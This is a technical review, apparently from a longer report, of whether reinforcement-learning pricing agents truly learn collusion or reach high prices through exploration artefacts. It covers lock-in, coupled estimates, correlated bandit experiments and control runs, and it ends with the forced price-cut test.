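Exploration can also end the high prices for a while. Suppose both agents have charged C for some time, so that Q(C) is 0.3375 for each. Agent A tries D once and earns 0.3679, and its Q(D) rises from 0.295 to 0.306. B's Q(C) drops to 0.305, which is still above its Q(D), so B stays at C and its Q(C) recovers. Later, B tries D. The table shows what happens next, with the Q-values at the end of each period.

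| Period | A charges | B charges | A's Q(C) | A's Q(D) | B's Q(C) | B's Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | C | C | 0.3375 | 0.3058 | 0.3375 | 0.2948 |
| 1 | C | D (trial) | 0.3046 | 0.3058 | 0.3375 | 0.3058 |
| 2 | D | C | 0.3046 | 0.3151 | 0.3046 | 0.3058 |
| 3 | D | D | 0.3046 | 0.3013 | 0.3046 | 0.2933 |
| 4 | C | C | 0.3095 | 0.3013 | 0.3095 | 0.2933 |

B cuts its price, A then cuts its own, both charge the low price for a period, and then both return to the high price. A cuts its price because its own profit from charging the high price has dropped. Neither agent has any record of what the other charged, but the sequence would look like punishment and forgiveness to anyone who saw only the prices.

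#### The continuous-time result

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such behaviour can last in a family of prisoner's dilemmas. Two players have $2 each and choose whether to put it into a pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Each ends up with $2g if both contribute and $2 if neither does. A player always does better by keeping the money, but the advantage shrinks as g approaches 2.

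The learning process is hard to analyse because it is random and moves in steps. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore make the steps smaller and more frequent until the randomness averages out. In the limit, each Q-value changes smoothly at the rate of its expected update, which depends on how often the agent takes that action. With ε = 0.1, an agent takes its preferred action 95 percent of the time and the other action 5 percent of the time, so it updates the preferred action's Q-value 19 times as often.

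If both agents start from the same values, a single point describes them both, with Q(C) on one axis and Q(D) on the other. The two estimates are equal along the diagonal. Where Q(C) is higher, both agents mostly cooperate, and their occasional trials of D slowly raise Q(D), which moves the point toward the diagonal. Where Q(D) is higher, both mostly defect, which quickly lowers Q(D) and also moves the point toward the diagonal. The sliding region is the part of the diagonal that the point moves toward from both sides. A point that reaches it cannot leave on either side, so it slides along the diagonal until it stops where the two movements balance.

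This resting point is what remains of the cycles in the table once the steps have become infinitely small. The agents divide their time between C and D there, with at least half of it at C. For g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 99 percent. The resting point exists only if

$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

This limit is about 18 percent for g = 1.2 and 67 percent for g = 1.8. If the agents explore more than that, they always end up defecting. If they explore less, whether they end up defecting or at the cooperative resting point depends on their starting values. Banchio and Mantegazza note that most studies of Q-learning in games use an exploration rate of 10 percent or less.

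They trace the effect to agents updating their estimates for some actions faster than for others. An agent that updates all its estimates equally fast learns to take an action that is best whatever the other agents do, if the game has one. An agent can update them equally fast by calculating after each period what every other price would have earned, which researchers call synchronous updating.

The proof assumes that both agents start from the same values. If they start from different values, the system can be chaotic, though simulated agents still behave much the same on average. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, simulates memoryless agents with different exploration rates and finds phases in which only one agent defects, between phases of joint cooperation and joint defection. The agent that explores more learns sooner that defecting is more profitable,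 and exploits the slower agent for a while. Firms that choose their own exploration rates therefore explore more than would be best for their joint profit. But Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium of this choice, both firms still earn more than they would under competition.

Conjeaud recounts a 2024 proof by Dolgopolov that if memoryless ε-greedy agents play a prisoner's dilemma and exploration becomes vanishingly rare, joint defection is the only outcome that is stable in the long run. This seems to contradict spontaneous coupling, but both results can be true because Banchio and Mantegazza keep exploration constant and shrink the learning steps. Together, the results suggest that coupled agents may keep prices high for a very long time, though perhaps not permanently.

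The 2020 agents do remember prices and stop exploring, and roughly two thirds of the sessions ended with constant prices instead of cycles, but coupling could still have played a part. In the example above, if both agents stop exploring at any point in the table, they end up at C, because joint defection lowers Q(D) until they switch back. They then have no reason to leave. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that, similarly, in the full market coupling brings the agents to high prices and the end of exploration keeps them there. They call the result a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's estimates are right for outcomes that still occur but may be wrong for others.

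### Correlated experiments

In spontaneous coupling, the agents experiment independently and only their estimates move together. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) describe a case where the experiments coincide. Their firms use a bandit algorithm, a method for finding the best of several options by trying them repeatedly. Each firm ignores its rival's price and treats any effect of that price on its own profit as random noise.

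The algorithm is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In period t, it gives each price an index:

$$\text{index} = \text{average profit at this price so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where n counts the periods in which the firm has charged this price. The firm then charges the price with the highest index. The second term favours prices with few trials. Apart from ties, nothing in this rule is random.

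Hansen and colleagues prove that two such firms end up charging the high price almost all the time if there are two prices, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and demand has no random component. Each firm must try both prices once in the first two periods. If they try them in the same order, both record 0.3375 for C and 0.2229 for D in the two-price game. If they try them in opposite orders, both record 0.1180 for C and 0.3679 for D. Either way, the two firms have identical records after period 2, so they choose the same price in every later period. Each firm then earns 0.3375 whenever they choose C and 0.2229 whenever they choose D, so the averages come to favor C even if D looked better at first. The firms still return to D occasionally, but always together and less and less often. The formula implies that D accounts for about 7 percent of the first 10,000 periods and 0.2 percent of the first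 million.

With more than two prices, the effect amounts to a mistake about demand. In their simulated market, a firm sells

0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price

units at no cost, so the competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. If the two prices always move together, a firm that charges 0.10 more loses 0.09 units through its own price and gains 0.06 through its rival's. It sees a net loss of 0.03 and concludes that demand is only a third as sensitive to its price as it really is. A firm with that estimate would charge 0.48/(2 × 0.3) = 0.80, exactly the monopoly price.

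Random shocks to profit disturb this agreement because they give the two firms different records. Hansen and colleagues ran 500 simulations of two million periods at each of seven noise levels, with 91 possible prices. When the shocks ranged from −10 to 10, the median price was 0.47, and the two firms' prices were within one cent of each other in 3 percent of the simulations. When the shocks ranged only from −0.1 to 0.1, the median price was 0.75, and the firms' prices were that close in 69 percent of the simulations. In a control where both firms used an ε-greedy algorithm that tried a random price 1 percent of the time, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

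This control seems to conflict with Banchio and Mantegazza, whose ε-greedy agents do keep prices high. The likely reason is that the agents in the control average all their past profits at a price with equal weight. A rarely tried price has few observations, so each new one moves its average a lot, which roughly makes up for the rarity. The agents therefore learn about all prices at close to equal speeds, and equal speeds prevent coupling. A Q-learner with a constant α does not compensate for rarity in this way.

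It is less clear how much symmetry the effect requires. Bichler and colleagues found high prices among bandit algorithms only when all sellers used the same symmetric version of certain algorithms, such as UCB, and the effect vanished as the number of sellers grew. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports that high prices may persist despite slight asymmetry or randomness, for example in how UCB breaks ties.

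Evidence from real markets is thin. Hansen and colleagues reanalysed the prices of 830 products on Amazon and found that the top two sellers' prices tended to be either nearly uncorrelated or almost perfectly correlated. Products with steadier demand, judged by the number of new reviews per day, had higher correlations, as the theory predicts. But the median correlation was 0.54 when neither seller appeared to use a pricing algorithm that tracks competitors and 0.14 when both did. This does not contradict the theory, which concerns algorithms that ignore competitors. However, ordinary sellers who react to the same costs would also produce correlated prices, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism is the only explanation.

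### Simultaneous exploration and apparent punishments

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, applies similar reasoning to the 2020 market. While the agents explore, each learns what its prices earn against a rival that is itself pricing partly at random. These estimates can differ greatly from what the same prices would earn once both agents make only greedy choices, but they persist because the agents learn slowly. As exploration fades, both agents may fail to discover the price cut that would now be profitable. The argument covers constant prices as well as cycles.

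Lambin also argues that the same process produces the apparent punishments, with no causal link between them and the high prices. The starting table suggests how this could happen. In states that the agents rarely visit, the Q-values may still reflect the time when the rival priced at random and the best price was 1.583. If two agents normally charge 1.776 and the evaluator forces one of them to cut its price, they may end up in such a state. Both would then charge about 1.583, and they might later return to 1.776. The drop would look like retaliation, although neither agent had learned it as a response to price cuts.

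The real agents' behaviour is a little more complicated. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a price cut, the rival's price fell by an average of 0.303 from 1.775, to about the competitive price. The agents had therefore learned something about these states that was not in the starting table. They may have learned to punish the cut, or only how to price against a rival that is charging little.

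Lambin's main evidence is a replication of the 2020 experiment in which agents without memory also ended up charging supracompetitive prices. Lambin takes this to refute the claim of genuine collusion. The result does show that high prices in this market do not require a reward-punishment scheme. But agents with memory may reach high prices in a different way, so the experiment cannot show that punishment plays no role when agents can learn it.

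### Too little exploration

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already reached a related diagnosis in a different kind of market. They studied a few agents that buy and sell a storable good, with battery operation as the application. Each agent bases its decisions only on past market prices and its own payoffs, so it cannot directly observe what any particular rival did. The agents still learned quickly to make decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than overly sophisticated algorithms.

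They also found that a regulator could bring the market to a socially desirable outcome by enforcing decentralized learning or by intervening suitably while the algorithms were still learning. This is useful to a regulator but is weak evidence about what caused the high prices. Competitive pricing is also stable once agents reach it, so an intervention during training might lead them there even if they would otherwise have learned a working punishment scheme.

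"Too little exploration" can mean that an agent never tried a price cut or that it tried cuts at the wrong time. In the 2020 set-up, the agents did try price cuts, but mostly early on, against rivals whose behaviour had little in common with their final policies. Each cell received roughly 20 random visits, which at α = 0.15 reduce the weight of its starting value to 0.85²⁰, or about 4 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's explanation that collusion survives because "deviation is never tried" is therefore too strong as a description of the whole run. Longer exploration by both agents at once would give them more trials but wouldn't solve the timing problem, because each would still be learning about a rival that was exploring too.

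### Telling these mechanisms from learned punishment

The prices that agents charge during training aren't enough to tell whether the agents have learned a strategy, since even agents without memory can go through what looks like a price war and a reconciliation. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that coupling is itself a form of collusion, partly because its outcomes are indistinguishable from those of a market in which firms monitor each other imperfectly and punish. An evaluator therefore has to inspect the agents' tables or change the experiment.

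| Explanation | Observation in its favour | Observation in favour of learned punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | At the high price, the Q-values for price cuts have had few or only early updates, and the cuts would earn more than these values indicate | The Q-values for cuts are about right, and staying at the high price earns more |
| Coupled estimates | Agents respond to price cuts while they are learning, but not once the evaluator has frozen their tables | The frozen rival still lowers its price after a cut, and this makes the cut unprofitable |
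| Correlated experiments | The firms try the same prices at the same times, and prices fall when each firm's experiments have their own random timing | Prices stay high with independent timing, because the rival responds to each cut |
| Simultaneous exploration | Prices are as high in sessions where the rival barely responds to cuts as in sessions where it responds strongly | High prices last only in sessions where the response makes cuts unprofitable |
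| Too little exploration | An agent that explores further against its frozen partner starts to undercut it | The agent explores further and keeps its price high |

The last of these checks is useful whichever mechanism the evaluator suspects. A Q-learner will find a best response to a frozen partner, whose policy no longer changes, if it explores for long enough. If the learner starts to undercut its partner, it had been missing a profitable price cut. If it keeps charging the high price, the partner's policy makes cuts unprofitable.

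The evaluator has to run this check on both agents and return them to the high price after each trial. Without this reset, a partner that plays grim trigger would stay at the low price after the first experimental cut. The learner would soon charge the low price as well, and the evaluator might conclude that the first cut was profitable, although it lowered the learner's total profit.

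## Control runs for exploration, starting values and algorithm choice

An evaluator can learn a lot about a pricing experiment by changing it and training new agents. If a learned punishment scheme keeps prices high, prices should fall when punishment becomes impossible or worthless, and they should not depend much on arbitrary choices such as the starting table. These control runs take little computing time; Calvano and colleagues note that one session of their 2020 experiment takes only a few seconds.

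### Checking the training

The stopping rule in the 2020 experiment requires 100,000 periods without a change in either agent's policy. At the main setting, sessions take more than 1.5 million periods on average to meet it, and by then exploration has almost ended. In the last 100,000 periods of a session that stops at period 1.5 million, each agent chooses at random only about 300 times, while its table has 3,375 cells. Meeting the rule therefore shows that the policies have stopped changing, but this would also happen if the agents had simply stopped exploring.

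A fixed training budget is even weaker, because it may end a session while the policies are still changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair for two million steps and restarted the market from a random state every 10,000 steps. When they retrained five pairs under the 2020 rule, without restarts, the average best-response gain was 10.4 percent instead of 17.5 percent. The training regime probably explains some of the missed profit in their main population, but five pairs are too few to estimate how much.

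The number of sessions matters because each session is only one observation, however long it lasts. Its two agents shape each other's policies, so they don't count as separate observations. Calvano and colleagues use 1,000 sessions for each setting, which gives an estimated share near one half a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The standard error would be 5 points with 100 sessions and 22 points with five.

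An average over sessions can also hide different outcomes. At the main setting, Calvano and colleagues found that both agents charged the same constant price in 28 percent of sessions and different constant prices in 37 percent. Another 24 percent ended in a two-period price cycle and 12 percent in a longer one. The profit gain was 0.87 when both agents charged the same constant price and 0.79 in the longer cycles. More modern algorithms need at least as many sessions. Frick cites a 2018 finding that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, failed to learn any sensible rule in around two thirds of trials on continuous control tasks.

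#### How often exploration reaches each cell

A cell of the table belongs to one state and one price. For random exploration alone to reach it, three things must happen. Both agents must have drawn the two prices that make up the state in the previous period, and the agent must now draw the price in question. Each draw requires the agent to be exploring, with probability ε, and to hit one of m prices. The chance in any period is therefore about ε³/m³. Summed over the whole session, with ε falling as e^(−βt), this gives

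$$\frac{1}{m^3}\int_0^\infty e^{-3\beta t}\,dt = \frac{1}{3\beta m^3}$$

With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶ and m = 15, the result is 24.7 visits, whereas Calvano and colleagues report about 20. Counting only random draws that land on a price other than the greedy one removes the difference, because each of the three draws then contributes a factor of 14/15 and the count falls to 20.1. The same correction gives their figure of 4 visits at the upper limit of β, 2 × 10⁻⁵.

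Either way, the number is less reassuring than it looks, because half of these visits fall in the first 58,000 periods, when each agent still chooses at random at least 79 percent of the time. Nine tenths fall in the first 192,000, when that probability is still at least 46 percent. An evaluator should therefore count visits late in training separately.

A very low count is still a clear warning. Calvano and colleagues blame poor coverage for the high prices that Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 among short-sighted agents. Those agents used Boltzmann exploration, which tries a price more often the higher its Q-value and becomes greedier as a temperature parameter falls. Calvano and colleagues think the temperature fell so fast that it undermined learning.

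### Markets where punishment cannot work

The next step is to train agents with no memory or a discount factor near zero, for whom competitive pricing is the only equilibrium. If they still charge high prices, the training procedure can produce high prices on its own.

The 2020 agents nearly passed the control run without memory. Their average profit gain was 0.185, according to the appendix by Calvano and colleagues, compared with 0.12 from rounding up the competitive price alone. They played the one-period equilibrium in just over a quarter of sessions, and in the rest they missed only 1.3 percent of profit on average.

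The appendix gives a β of 10⁻⁴ and a convergence time of only 5,000 periods for this control, which is odd because the agents would still be choosing at random 61 percent of the time at that point. The run would be worth repeating with exploration carried to its end, especially since Lambin's replication found supracompetitive prices among memoryless agents.

#### Optimistic initialization

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) reports a much larger failure. Two firms sell identical products at a cost of 2 per unit. Buyers purchase one unit in total from the cheaper firm if its price is at most 10, and the firms split the sale if their prices are equal. The monopoly price is therefore 10, and the competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13 on a grid of 100 prices. The agents have no memory and give no weight to future profit. Across 100 simulated runs, the median final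 price was 8.34, and no run ended with a price below 5.06.

These agents explore through optimistic initialization and never choose at random. All their value estimates start too high, between 10 and 20, although no price can earn more than 8. Each time an agent charges a price, its estimate for that price moves a tenth of the way toward the profit it has just earned. Once that estimate falls below the estimate for another price, the agent switches to the other price, and in this way it tries every price.

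In one run the agents settled at 8.89, where they split the sale and earn 3.445 each. Either could cut its price one step to 8.79, take the whole sale and earn 6.79, nearly twice as much. But suppose one agent's estimate of its earnings at 8.79 started at 15, and the rival was cheaper each time the agent tried that price. After 14 such trials the estimate is 15 × 0.9¹⁴ = 3.43, just below 3.445, so the agent has no reason to try 8.79 again. It abandoned that price because of what the rival was charging then, and never finds out what it would earn now.

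This example suggested that the collusion in earlier studies might be spurious too, because most of them also used agents that update one estimate at a time. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, replied that the spurious collusion in this example came from how its agents explored. The agents in their 2020 study explored at random and started from the neutral values of the standard set-up.

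Calvano and colleagues developed the comparison further in 2023. They again used identical products, but with a cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 possible prices, two of them below cost. They ran 1,000 simulations per setting. One group of agents explored at random, with α = 0.3 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁴. The other was always greedy and started from random values that were all above the true ones.

| Agents | Random exploration | Optimistic initialization |
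|---|---|---|
| No memory | Almost always about 1.07, the lowest price above cost, and never more than one step higher | Well above cost |
| One-period memory, δ near 0 | Competitive | High |
| One-period memory, high δ | High, with more than 80 percent of monopoly profit | High |

With 100 possible prices instead of 15, memoryless agents that explored at random ended up pricing almost exactly at cost. When Calvano and colleagues mixed the two methods, prices moved closer to cost as random exploration got more weight. They also note that Sutton and Barto, in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, warn against optimistic initialization in changing environments, and a market changes when the rival is learning.

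The comparison shows convincingly that memoryless Q-learners can learn to undercut each other, and that optimistic initialization can prevent it. It is less conclusive about agents with memory. A memoryless agent has only 15 estimates to learn, and with this β random exploration visits each of them about 167 times. An agent with one period of memory has 3,375 estimates. If the agents with memory used the same β, the only value the paper gives, random exploration would visit each estimate 0.25 times on average. The training that is enough for a memoryless agent may not be enough for one with memory, so an evaluator should compare the two after the same average number of exploratory visits per estimate.

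Random exploration does not guarantee competitive prices either. Firms may use much simpler software that estimates demand from past prices and sales, then charges the price that looks best. This software ignores competitors, so it cannot punish them. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) proves that firms using it can still end up with supracompetitive prices, even after an initial phase of independent random pricing. This happens if the prices they explore lie close enough together, within a region that covers a nontrivial share of the possibilities.

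#### Reducing patience step by step

Lowering the discount factor while keeping the memory is a better-matched control, because the table stays the same size. In the 2020 market, Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 percent at δ = 0.95 to 16 percent at δ = 0.35, which is little more than the gain from rounding up the competitive price.

As δ fell further, the gain rose again slightly, although collusion should be even harder for agents that care less about the future. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. Once the estimates have settled, a Q-value equals π/(1 − δ), so current profit makes up a fraction 1 − δ of it. An update therefore gives new profit a relative weight of α(1 − δ). With α = 0.15, this weight is 0.0075 at δ = 0.95, 0.0975 at δ = 0.35 and 0.15 at δ = 0. The impatient agents forget up to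 20 times faster, which makes it harder for them to learn from a rival that is still experimenting.

The explanation is plausible, and an evaluator could test it by lowering α along with δ so that α(1 − δ) stays at 0.0075. The test would require more exploration. With α = 0.0075 and δ = 0, a cell's starting value still has a weight of 86 percent in its estimate after 20 visits, and that weight falls to 5 percent only after about 400 visits. The slowest-fading exploration in the 2020 experiments would provide roughly that many.

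Theory gives only a loose prediction for the curve as a whole. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price optimally earns 0.412 once instead of 0.3375, and a grim trigger then holds it to 0.2229. The cut does not pay if δ is at least

$$\frac{0.412 - 0.3375}{0.412 - 0.2229} \approx 0.39$$

The monopoly price remains sustainable for δ well below 0.95, yet the simulated gain starts to fall long before δ reaches 0.39. The gradual decline must therefore come from the learning process rather than from a loss of equilibria. This doesn't refute the strategic reading, since agents may fail to find an equilibrium that exists.

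If high prices disappear when the discount factor δ is lowered to near zero, they depend on what the agents expect to happen later. This rules out explanations that work equally well at δ = 0. It is consistent with a learned strategy but doesn't establish one, because the agents' expectations may be wrong. At δ = 0.95, the estimated value of future play makes up about 95 percent of a Q-value. An agent that wrongly believes a price cut leads to poor profits afterwards will therefore keep its price high, and it will stop doing so once δ is close to zero and that belief no longer counts. Varying δ would give the same result for this agent as for one that is right about its rival's response.

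Varying the discount factor δ is more useful when prices stay high even at δ = 0. Asker and colleagues tested agents with optimistic initialization and one period of memory, in a market where the monopoly price was 10 and the cost was 2. The mean price was 8.73 at δ = 0 and 9.83 at δ = 0.95. Without memory, it was 8.33. Raising δ did increase prices, but most of the increase over the competitive price was already present at δ = 0.

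### Starting values and the price grid

A learned strategy may depend somewhat on the starting table or the available prices, because several equilibria exist and the course of learning selects among them. But if a small change to either removed the high prices altogether, one would suspect that the set-up had produced them. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tried several alternatives, with memory and δ = 0.95. The last column below gives the share of sessions in which both agents played a best response at the prices they actually charged.

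| Change to the 2020 experiment | Profit gain Δ | Sessions in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 51% |
| Starting values assume that the rival charges the competitive price | 0.73 | 65% |
| Starting values assume that the rival plays grim trigger | 0.72 | 64% |
| All starting values equal to 5, near the usual average | 0.79 | 62% |
| Random starting values between 0 and 10 | 0.88 | 24% |
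| All starting values equal to 10, no random exploration | 0.98 | 53% |
| 15 prices spread over a wider range | 0.76 | 73% |
| 15 prices, the lowest just below cost | 0.61 | 87% |
| 50 prices on the standard range | 0.71 | 15% |
| 100 prices on the standard range | 0.70 | 68% |

Supracompetitive prices persist under every change, so they do not depend on one particular table or grid, but their level varies a good deal. The highest gains are not the best supported. Random starting values raised the gain slightly but halved the share of sessions in equilibrium, which suggests that some of those high prices result from mistakes.

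The row with all values at 10 uses optimistic initialization, since even permanent monopoly pricing is worth only 6.75. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues took the almost perfect collusion in these sessions as a sign of very effective learning, because the agents had systematically visited every cell. In 2023, they showed that optimistic initialization also produces high prices where collusion is impossible. Optimistic agents may therefore reach a profit gain of 0.98 with or without a punishment scheme, so the earlier result needs support from tests of the policies themselves.

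By contrast, the grid that starts just below cost gives the lowest gain in the table but perhaps the best evidence for learned collusion. Its centre is close to the competitive price, like the centres of the two grids on which random pricing scores −0.44 and −0.51. The agents therefore rose to 0.61 from a much lower starting point. In 87 percent of sessions, neither agent could have gained by changing its policy at the prices they charged.

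#### Finer grids

Two experiments with finer price grids seem to contradict each other. The profit gain in the 2020 experiment was still 0.70 with 100 prices, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that their price index fell to less than half its usual level.

| Number of prices | Δ, 2020 | Random visits per cell, 2020 | CI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.85 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
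| 100 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 200 | not run | not run | 0.23 |

Part of the contradiction comes from the difference in scale. If both agents charge the same constant price, a Δ of 0.70 corresponds to a CI of about 0.50, and a CI of 0.24 to a Δ of about 0.37. The 2020 agents with 100 prices still did considerably better on either scale.

The rest is probably due to the training budget. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues held β constant as they refined the grid, so by the formula above, random exploration reached only one cell in twelve with 100 prices. But their sessions continued until the policies had been stable for 100,000 periods, whereas the 2026 sessions stopped after two million steps regardless of table size.

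Extra time helps even after random exploration has ended, because the "neutral" starting values are slightly optimistic. On the 15-price grid, the best price against a random rival, 1.583, starts with a value of about 6.28, but two agents that both charge it forever earn only 5.33 each. As they keep charging it, its estimated value soon falls below that of the next-best price, which started at 6.24. Agents can try many prices this way without any random choices, but it takes a long time with a million cells or more. That would explain why the 2026 agents ended near their first choice.

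Both experiments changed the grid and the coverage together, so neither isolates the effect of having more prices. To isolate it, an evaluator would have to lower β in proportion to 1/m³. With 100 prices, exploration would then fade about 300 times more slowly.

### Learning rates and the amount of exploration

Over the 2020 parameter grid, where random visits per cell ranged from about 4 to about 450, more exploration generally raised prices. If high prices persisted only because agents explored too little, it should have lowered them. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and the learning rate low, although lowering either α or β too far eventually reduced it.

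A run with three firms supports the same conclusion. Each agent's table then has 50,625 cells, and at the usual β each cell gets only about one random visit. When Calvano and colleagues reduced β to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which by the same kind of calculation gives about 20 visits per cell, the profit gain rose from 0.64 to 0.75 and the share of sessions in equilibrium rose from 18 to 31 percent. They also lowered the learning rate from 0.15 to 0.05, so the added exploration may not be the only cause of these increases.

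This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the spurious reading, in which agents haven't tried enough price cuts, but it isn't evidence against the version in which they tried them at the wrong time.

Agents that remember two periods can follow every strategy available to agents that remember one, and many more, yet their profit gain was only 0.57. Their tables have about 760,000 cells, most of which random exploration never reached. A drop like this is weak evidence that collusion is harder with longer memory, though an evaluator who looked only at the profit gain might draw that conclusion.

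Giving the two agents different parameters tests explanations that rely on symmetry. Calvano and colleagues kept one agent at the standard values and changed the other's learning rate to 0.05 or 0.30, or halved or doubled its β. The profit gain stayed between 0.77 and 0.82. High prices in this market therefore don't require synchronized learning, although they do when two firms use the deterministic bandit algorithm that Hansen and colleagues studied. The test is weaker evidence against coupled estimates, which could persist under mild asymmetry.

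The exploration rule also made little difference to profits, but the quality of the learned policies differed considerably. Agents with Boltzmann exploration reached a profit gain of 0.86 in under 400,000 periods, about a quarter of the usual time. But both agents played a best response in only 9 percent of these sessions, compared with 51 percent in the standard experiment. Calvano and colleagues conclude that such agents learn faster but less completely.

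### Changing the update rule

The standard Q-learner revises one estimate per period. Asker and colleagues call this asynchronous updating and compare it with synchronous updating, which also revises the estimates for the prices the agent did not charge. If a synchronous agent splits the sale at 8.89, it immediately revises its estimate for 8.79 to reflect that this price would have earned almost twice as much.

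With no memory and δ = 0, all 100 synchronous runs ended at the competitive price of 2.13, after about 105 periods. Asker and colleagues also prove that if synchronous agents in this setting settle on constant prices, those prices must form a one-period equilibrium. Asynchronous agents can instead settle at any price on the grid with positive probability.

They doubted that random exploration could have the same effect. When they added it to their optimistic asynchronous agents for 10,000 periods, the median price fell from 8.03 with the least exploration to 4.15 with the most, still about twice the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues took this decline as confirmation that random exploration works.

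The two results differ less than they seem to. In the runs with the most exploration, the agents were still choosing at random 40 percent of the time when Asker and colleagues switched exploration off. The agents then had to price against a greedy rival after learning against a partly random one. In the 2023 comparison, exploration faded gradually and the agents started from neutral values. How exploration ends probably matters as much as the amount of exploration.

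#### What synchronous learners need to know

Calvano and colleagues object that synchronous agents are not fully autonomous, because somebody has to supply the structural knowledge the agents use to calculate the profits of untried prices. The agents' behaviour then depends on that knowledge. According to Calvano and colleagues, the designers in this case had built in the assumption that rivals would behave competitively.

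Asker and colleagues reply in effect that real sellers know something about demand. A shopkeeper who sees how much sells at one price has some idea of what would sell at another. They tested an agent whose only built-in information about demand is that raising the price never increases sales. If this agent charges 5 and sells nothing, it lowers its estimate for 6, because it would have sold nothing at that price either. Adding this information brought all prices down to between 2.03 and 3.84.

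The objection is fair if the question is what software could learn without help, but it matters less for a control run. An evaluator who knows the demand function can use synchronous updating as a diagnostic even if no firm would use it. If prices then fall to the competitive level, the original agents lacked information that would have led them to undercut.

However, firms may not want better software. Asker and colleagues calculate that prices are high if both firms use asynchronous agents and competitive if either switches to synchronous ones. A firm therefore never gains by choosing the synchronous version, even though that version learns faster and makes fewer mistakes. This weakens the argument that firms would soon discard software that fails to optimize.

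#### Patient agents with synchronous updating

The results are less clear-cut when agents remember the last prices and care about the future. The table gives the median prices that Asker and colleagues found. The grid for the patient agents had only 25 prices, and the highest competitive price on it was 2.51.

| Updating | No memory, δ = 0 | Memory, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 8.34 | 10.00 |
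| Using only the direction of demand | All runs between 2.03 and 3.84 | 7.50 |
| Synchronous | 2.13 | 6.25 |

Synchronous agents price competitively when that is the only equilibrium, and well above the competitive level when collusion is possible. Calvano and colleagues treat this as evidence of genuine collusion, and consider it stronger because collusion is harder for these agents to learn.

But patient synchronous agents can also keep their prices high by mistake. They correctly calculate what a price cut would earn in the current period, but for later periods they rely on their estimates for the state that follows the cut. If no agent cuts its price, they don't visit that state. Asker and colleagues point out that the estimates then depend on the random starting values and any earlier experiments, and need not match what the agent would actually earn.

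In the two-price game, suppose that both agents have come to charge C and their estimate for it has reached 6.75. Each calculates in every period that D would have earned 0.3679, and adds 0.95 times the value V of the state it would have reached. It stays at C as long as

$$0.3679 + 0.95\,V < 6.75, \quad\text{that is,}\quad V < 6.72.$$

The best price in that state starts with a value of 5.908 in the standard table, which already satisfies the condition. Two synchronous agents could therefore charge the monopoly price forever without either having learned how the other responds to a price cut.

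## Forcing a price cut and reading the response

If two agents never cut their prices, their recent play doesn't show what a cut would cost them. An evaluator can find out by forcing one. This is the forced deviation test, which economists call impulse-response analysis. It was the main evidence for punishment in the 2020 experiment, and much of the later dispute is about how to interpret its results.

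### The procedure

1. Freeze both policies after training.
2. Let the agents play until they repeat the same prices or the same price cycle.
3. Change one agent's price for one period, while its rival charges whatever its own policy prescribes.
4. Release the agent, so that both follow their frozen policies again, and record both prices until they settle.
5. Compare the agent's discounted profit with what it would have earned undisturbed.

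The comparison in the last step is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{\,t-1}\left(\pi_t^{\text{forced}} - \pi_t^{\text{undisturbed}}\right)$$

where period 1 is the period of the forced price. If G is negative, the cut did not pay. Two frozen policies with 225 states must start repeating themselves within 225 periods, so the evaluator can calculate the infinite sum exactly. Stopping early can distort it. At δ = 0.95, everything after period 40 still has 13 percent of the total weight. That is harmless if the agents are back at their original prices by then, but not if they have settled somewhere else.

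In the two-price game, an agent at the high price earns 6.75 if nobody disturbs it. The table shows what happens when the evaluator forces firm 1 to charge D once. Each pair of letters gives firm 1's price, then firm 2's.

| Both agents play | Prices after the forced cut | Firm 1's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | (C,C) at once | 6.78 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (D,D) once, then (C,C) | 6.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | (C,D) and (D,C) in turn, forever | 4.92 |
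| Grim trigger | (D,D) forever | 4.60 |

The price cut is profitable only when both agents always charge C. In two of the three pairs of agents for which the cut is unprofitable, prices never recover, so deterrence doesn't require a return to high prices. An evaluator should therefore count recoveries separately from unprofitable cuts.

Recovery does give some evidence of which rule the agents learned. Calvano and colleagues (2020) never observed grim trigger, and they argue that agents who experiment a lot could hardly keep it, because one random cut would trap both in a long price war. In the two-price simulations by den Boer and colleagues, 41 percent of sessions ended with both agents playing win-stay lose-shift and 2.4 percent with both playing grim trigger. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learners with human players in a repeated prisoner's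 dilemma. The Q-learners hardly ever chose grim trigger when the same two agents trained together throughout, but often did when the agents kept changing partners within a larger group.

### Choosing the shock

#### Size

The main shock in the 2020 experiment is a cut in one agent's price to the static best response, the price that earns the most in the current period against the rival's last price. If both agents charge 1.776, the static best response on the standard grid is 1.621. An agent that cuts to 1.621 earns 0.3535 in that period instead of 0.3223.

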